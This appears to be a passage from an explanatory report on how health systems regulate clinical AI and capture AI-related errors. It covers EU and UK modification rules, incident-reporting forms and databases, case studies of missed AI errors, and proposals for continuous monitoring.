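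**European Union.** The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. A hospital that modifies a system in this way legally becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. If the supplier's assessed documentation allows thresholds from 0.3% to 0.6%, moving the threshold from 0.56% to 0.4% should not count as a substantial modification, but raising it to 1.43% during a staff shortage might well count.

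Until these rules reach medical devices in August 2028, the MDR requires manufacturers of certified devices to get their notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. Article 72 of the AI Act will also require providers to monitor their systems after sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that this monitoring include missed diagnoses, results for subgroups and how often doctors override the software. The hospital holds much of that information, so the purchase contract has to specify who collects it.

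**United Kingdom.** The hospital has to reassess the hazards and revise its clinical safety case under DCB0160 before it changes a threshold, even within the range the supplier allows. The Clinical Safety Officer should see the latest results from re-reading and seeded cases, because a safety case that relies on last year's catch rate may be out of date. If the new setting is outside the supplier's instructions, the supplier has to change the product or its intended use first, which may involve its Approved Body. The MHRA's promised guidance on changes to AI devices may clarify which changes the supplier has to make.

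Nash and colleagues explain that UK radiation regulations currently require a human operator to sign off every X-ray report. A British hospital could use the AI to sort its queue or draft reports, but whatever threshold it set, it could not lawfully let the AI report 4,000 X-rays a month alone unless Parliament or ministers changed the rules. The rules don't affect DERM, because photographing a mole involves no radiation.

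## What incident reports show

An incident report exists only if someone notices that something went wrong, suspects the software and finds time to fill in a form, whereas an audit actively looks for failed checks. The reports so far show that people in working clinics and hospitals do let AI errors through, but they cannot show whether this happens more often under a heavy workload, because the forms rarely record whether anyone checked the AI's output or how busy that person was.

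### What each reporting route captures

The UK's Yellow Card scheme takes reports about medical devices, so a GP might reasonably assume that it does not cover voice tools that only draft text.

Learn from Patient Safety Events, NHS England's national database, covers anything unexpected that harmed a patient or could have done, whether or not a device was involved. A reporter who selects "IT systems or software" on the form enters the kind of system, its maker and its version number. A reporter who selects "device" enters the maker, model and serial number, but not the software version (NHS England, 2026). DERM is both software and a device, so its version may be missing if the reporter selects only "device".

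No question on the form mentions AI, although AI could be one of the answers to the question about the kind of system. The form also has no question about whether a clinician accepted or overrode a recommendation. The closest question is whether people's activities differed from what was expected, which could apply to a second reader who never opened the images. The only question related to workload is whether the availability of staff was a factor. In the earlier missed lung cancer example, the answer would cover the absent radiologist but not necessarily the 262 X-rays waiting.

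In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to the FDA, which publishes them in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again. Reportable events can involve user error. Each report is classified as a malfunction, injury or death. Problem codes add some detail, but *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into 27 top-level categories, only one of which covers software problems, including those involving AI. A frozen screen and a missed tumour can therefore fall into the same category.

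The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and within 10 if a patient has died. Governments must encourage clinicians and patients to report too, but the main duty falls on manufacturers. The regulation counts an error in use as an incident only when it is "due to ergonomic features" of the device. If a radiologist accepted a wrong result because the screen was confusing, the error would therefore count, but it might not if the screen was clear and the radiologist had 260 X-rays waiting.

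Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but for AI that is a medical device, it covers only breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. Harm to health, such as a missed cancer, would still be reported under the medical device rules. The AI Act would also require a report of the missed cancer only if, for example, the software had discriminated unlawfully against a group of patients. This duty should take effect in August 2028, like the Act's other duties for medical devices.

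The two systems with the most published detail compare as follows.

| What an investigator would want to know | Learn from Patient Safety Events | FDA reports |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI involved? | Kind of software, maker and version; no question names AI | One top-level category for all software problems |
| Did the clinician accept or override the output? | No question | Only if the reporter describes it |
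| How busy was the clinician? | Whether staff availability was a factor | Only if the reporter describes it |

### Five reports on voice tools

HSJ (2026), a trade journal for NHS managers, obtained MHRA figures showing that the Yellow Card scheme received five reports about voice tools in the 12 months to the start of May 2026. The MHRA said the reports concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent.

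GPs' own accounts suggest that errors are far more common than incident reports indicate. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Of those users, 45 saw errors often or always, and 20 of the 45 said the errors had significant to critical implications. The survey therefore found four times as many GPs who regularly saw potentially serious errors as there were incident reports from the whole country in a year.

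The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The GPs came from an online network and may not be typical, and more than half of the users rated the tool's notes as better than their standard ones. A GP who corrects a wrong dose in a draft has used the review as intended and may see nothing to report. But reporting those corrections would help other practices know what to look for.

The Yellow Card form was part of the problem. HSJ searched the scheme's website for the 23 voice-tool suppliers registered with NHS England and found only three. The MHRA replied that people could use a separate form, and has since added the other 20. Experts told HSJ that many healthcare providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it. Hugh Harvey, who founded the consultancy Hardian Health, blamed a lack of awareness and "the friction involved".

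Research on other devices and software gives further reasons why incidents go unreported. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists not connecting the harm with the device, not knowing how to report it, and a culture of not reporting. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey about electronic records, Swiss doctors preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors about a problem rather than use formal channels. A colleague can fix the patient's record the same day, but a national report brings the doctor no immediate benefit.

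Patients often find the errors, but many do not know that software wrote the note. For Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), YouGov surveyed 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year, and nearly 90% were not aware of an AI scribe. Many of their clinicians were presumably not using one, but a patient who was never told would have no reason to mention AI when complaining about a wrong diagnosis.

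The national database also has its sparsest coverage in general practice. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) counts 804,069 incidents from January to March 2026, of which GP practices recorded 1,554. Only 573 of England's 6,235 practices recorded any. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* reports that a single purchase by NHS Midlands made one company's voice tool available to 1,239 practices. Even if all 573 practices that recorded an incident were among those 1,239, more than half of the 1,239 would have recorded none that quarter.

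### What the FDA's reports count

Several research teams have searched the FDA's database for incident reports on AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for only 36 of the 691 devices it examined. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found the most reports. The totals differ because the teams chose different devices and periods, but the mix of reports is similar.

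| Study | Reports | Malfunctions | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues, 2010–2023 | 943 | 91% | 9% |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 489 | 94% | 6% |
| *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, 2015–2024 | over 1,460 | about 92% | 7.8% |

"Malfunction" mostly covers reports in which nobody was hurt, and it does not identify the cause. The nine-in-ten figure therefore does not show that most problems lie in the device rather than in how people use it. An earlier study by Lyell and colleagues tried to separate device problems from use problems in reports from 2015 to 2021. According to Babic and colleagues' summary, user errors and the way people applied the devices were particularly likely to cause harm. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that manufacturers had listed user error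 as a potential risk for only 30 of the 691 devices.

Two products also account for 594 of the 943 reports in Babic's data: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter. Using either one is unlike a radiologist checking an AI's reading of a scan. The two products may not be unusually unsafe, because nobody knows how often people use them, and their makers may report problems more diligently than others do.

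The database attributes two deaths to the glucose meter, but both reports describe the death as unrelated to the device. One of the reports more relevant to deferral concerns a heart analysis at a hospital in January 2019. The result was negative, and the patient later had serious chest pain and a further scan. Babic and colleagues include this report among the events whose classification does not match the description.

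The reports cannot be used to look for an effect of workload, because an investigator would need the date and place of an event to find out whether the ward was short of staff. All 943 reports omit the location, 32% omit the date, and 30% omit the reporter's occupation. Reports on AI devices had more of these gaps than reports on devices in general.

A rise in reports is hard to interpret even for a single product. TruDi is a navigation system that guides surgeons during sinus operations. According to *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Aaj News, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the maker added AI in 2021. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten patients had reportedly been injured.

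That is a large increase over a period only slightly longer, and it deserves investigation. But the figures do not include the number of operations, which may have grown. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* notes that the FDA does not intend such reports to determine causes. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, replies that the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong. The database is compatible with both positions, so it cannot settle whether the AI contributed.

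### Cases in which a person was supposed to check

Individual cases give a better idea of how a check fails. The best documented comes from a London GP practice. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening even though he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them looked through his records.

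They found a summary by Annie, an Anima Health tool that reads incoming documents and suggests a summary and codes for staff to review. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time, but the summary described chest pain, type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, and listed doses of medicines he was supposedly taking. It gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

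An NHS representative, Dr Matthew Noble, called it a "one-off case of human error". By this account, the practice's medical summariser (the staff member who enters information from letters into patients' records) had noticed the mistakes and begun to correct them, but was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Noble added that a human must review every document before anyone files or acts on it.

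If that is right, the reviewer caught the error, but it entered the record because the software allowed someone to save the uncorrected text. That is not automation bias, and training in how to spot AI mistakes would not have helped. A screen that kept only the edited version, or required a second confirmation before filing an untouched draft, might have. The phrase "human error" also leaves out the tool's part. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries.

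Workload may have contributed, since people with a full queue are easier to distract. But the explanation does not include how many documents the summariser had that day, and a phone call can distract someone with nothing else to do. The practice would need the save times and queue length to find out whether workload contributed, and a handoff record contains this kind of information.

A second case led to lasting injury. *A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare* describes an elderly patient who had fallen and could not move one shoulder properly. An AI tool identified a fracture on the X-ray, and the radiologist confirmed it, but the radiologist's report did not mention that the shoulder was also dislocated. The emergency doctor, who had little experience of reading X-rays, trusted the report. An orthopaedic surgeon heard about the fracture from colleagues and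 recommended follow-up in two weeks. New X-rays revealed the dislocation only after that wait, and the patient was left with a torn tendon and a severely stiff shoulder.

The software was right about the fracture, so the radiologist had no wrong output to override. A log would show a handoff, a review and an agreement, all as the rule required. The radiologist may have stopped searching once the AI's finding accounted for the pain, as in the mammogram example described earlier. However, radiologists also miss second injuries without AI, and the account gives no information about how busy the department was. Two more doctors relied on the report, so the incomplete check affected their work too.

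Errors in letters and notes tend to surface only when the patient reads them. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports on a woman who had agreed to AI transcription and then found that a medical letter described drug use she had never engaged in. One of the 44 people who sent their experiences to Healthwatch was a health professional who found a wrong diagnosis in their own summary. They got it corrected but were told it was a typo. If a practice records such an event as a typo or human error, nobody searching for AI incidents will find it.

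Healthwatch also cautions that it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes. Stories like these cannot provide that comparison, because nobody collects equivalent stories about notes that doctors typed themselves.

### No mention of AI in the Veterans Affairs system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a public health system for veterans, and its staff can use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. The department's independent Office of Inspector General (OIG) reviewed the tools between October 2025 and February 2026. Its early warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (VA OIG, 2026), reported in January that the health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

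VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) gave the full findings in June. Staff were clearly using the tools for patient care. Of 135 prompts they had shared with each other in one app, 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes. The inspectors also searched the VA's patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none.

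The true count is very unlikely to be zero. The inspectors cite research on AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was fabricated, and 44% of those fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Staff may have corrected many such errors, but probably not all. The form had no AI category, and the VA could not tell afterwards which notes a chat tool had helped to write. A safety manager might file an event under what happened to the patient, such as a wrong dose, without knowing that AI was involved.

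In 2025 the centre, anticipating the problem, asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes, but the request led to no formal decision. The VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and put the responsibility on individual users. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas these tools write new text that can go straight into a patient's notes. The VA was already applying stricter safeguards, including testing before use and continued monitoring, to a separate AI scribe that did much the same job.

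The VA accepted two of the inspector general's three recommendations and agreed with the third in principle. It plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and to teach staff to recognise AI-related events, with a target date of April 2027. The category will help only if the person reporting knows that AI was involved, so the VA also needs to label the notes.

### Whether the reports show erosion under workload

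Incident reports do not demonstrate that clinicians miss a larger share of AI errors when they are busier or as months go by. Calculating that share requires the number of AI errors that clinicians received as well as the number they missed, and no reporting system collects the first figure. The London case weakly suggests that interruptions can make a check fail, and the shoulder case is consistent with automation bias, but both are single events with no record of workload.

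The number of reports could fall as checking gets worse. Suppose clinicians miss 10 AI errors in a quiet month and staff report half of them, filing 5 reports. In a busy month with the same number of handoffs, clinicians miss 20, but staff have less time for forms and report only a fifth, filing 4. These figures are invented, but experts told HSJ that being too busy is one reason for the shortage of Yellow Cards.

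A more basic difficulty is that a clinician who accepts a wrong result without noticing the error cannot report it, and one who realises later would have to report their own mistake. *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, found that incident reports are not neutral accounts of events, because system design, organisational culture and the reporter's sense of personal risk all shape them. At most trusts, the typical incident enters the national NHS database on the day it happens, so the system works best for events that somebody notices at once, such as a fall. A melanoma in a patient whom DERM discharged might take a year to be discovered.

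Incident rates are also an unreliable way to compare safety between hospitals. Among England's acute trusts, reported incidents ranged from 9 to 124 per 1,000 bed days, and NHS England warns that a low rate may reflect poor recording and a high rate a culture of open reporting. A trust that reports no AI incidents could therefore have excellent checks or no checks at all.

Published research has a similar gap. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, found that none of its 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. The Penda Health trial in Kenya is an exception. The experiments described earlier are still better evidence on the effect of workload than any incident report, even though few of them varied workload.

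For these reasons, some safety researchers want health services to monitor AI continuously instead of waiting for reports. Airlines do this with flight data, which can reveal a risky pattern of landings before any aircraft crashes. A hospital could do the same with its handoff log and results from seeded cases. The argument is convincing for erosion, which is gradual and produces no single event that anyone would think to report. Its main weakness is that the supplier, the hospital and the GP each hold part of the data, and any of them may be reluctant to share it after a serious incident.

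It is unclear who in England would combine incident reports from different organisations. In *NHS*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, Baroness Merron (2026) said that local NHS organisations are responsible for monitoring the AI tools in use. Their record with other software is not encouraging. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026) found that lessons about electronic prescribing often spread through informal networks, and that many trusts lacked the resources or skills to assess the risks properly.

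Hospitals would still need incident reports alongside monitoring, because they can only monitor what they have thought to measure. Nobody would have designed an indicator for letters from "Health Hospital", and a patient and a nurse were the ones who found one. Reports are useful for revealing unexpected kinds of failure, and an audit can then measure how common each kind is.

A full investigation can go further than either in explaining a single failure, because investigators can interview staff and reconstruct what was on the screen. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* describes an inquiry into how voice tools have contributed or could contribute to harm, and who is accountable for their safety locally and nationally. HSSIB began the inquiry partly because of signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents were not mature enough to reveal new risks, and it expects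 to publish in summer 2027. The inquiry concentrates on adult care in acute hospitals, so a case like the one at the London GP practice would fall outside its main focus. It may establish that workload contributed to particular errors, but it is unlikely to produce a rate.

Most national reports begin as entries in a hospital's own system, so a hospital could add a question there about whether AI was involved without waiting for the national forms to change. It could also link each report to the handoff log so that staff do not have to supply the other details from memory. One suggestion in the Swiss survey is a reporting button inside the patient record that would let a doctor attach a screenshot and technical details. The doctor would then mainly have to describe what went wrong.
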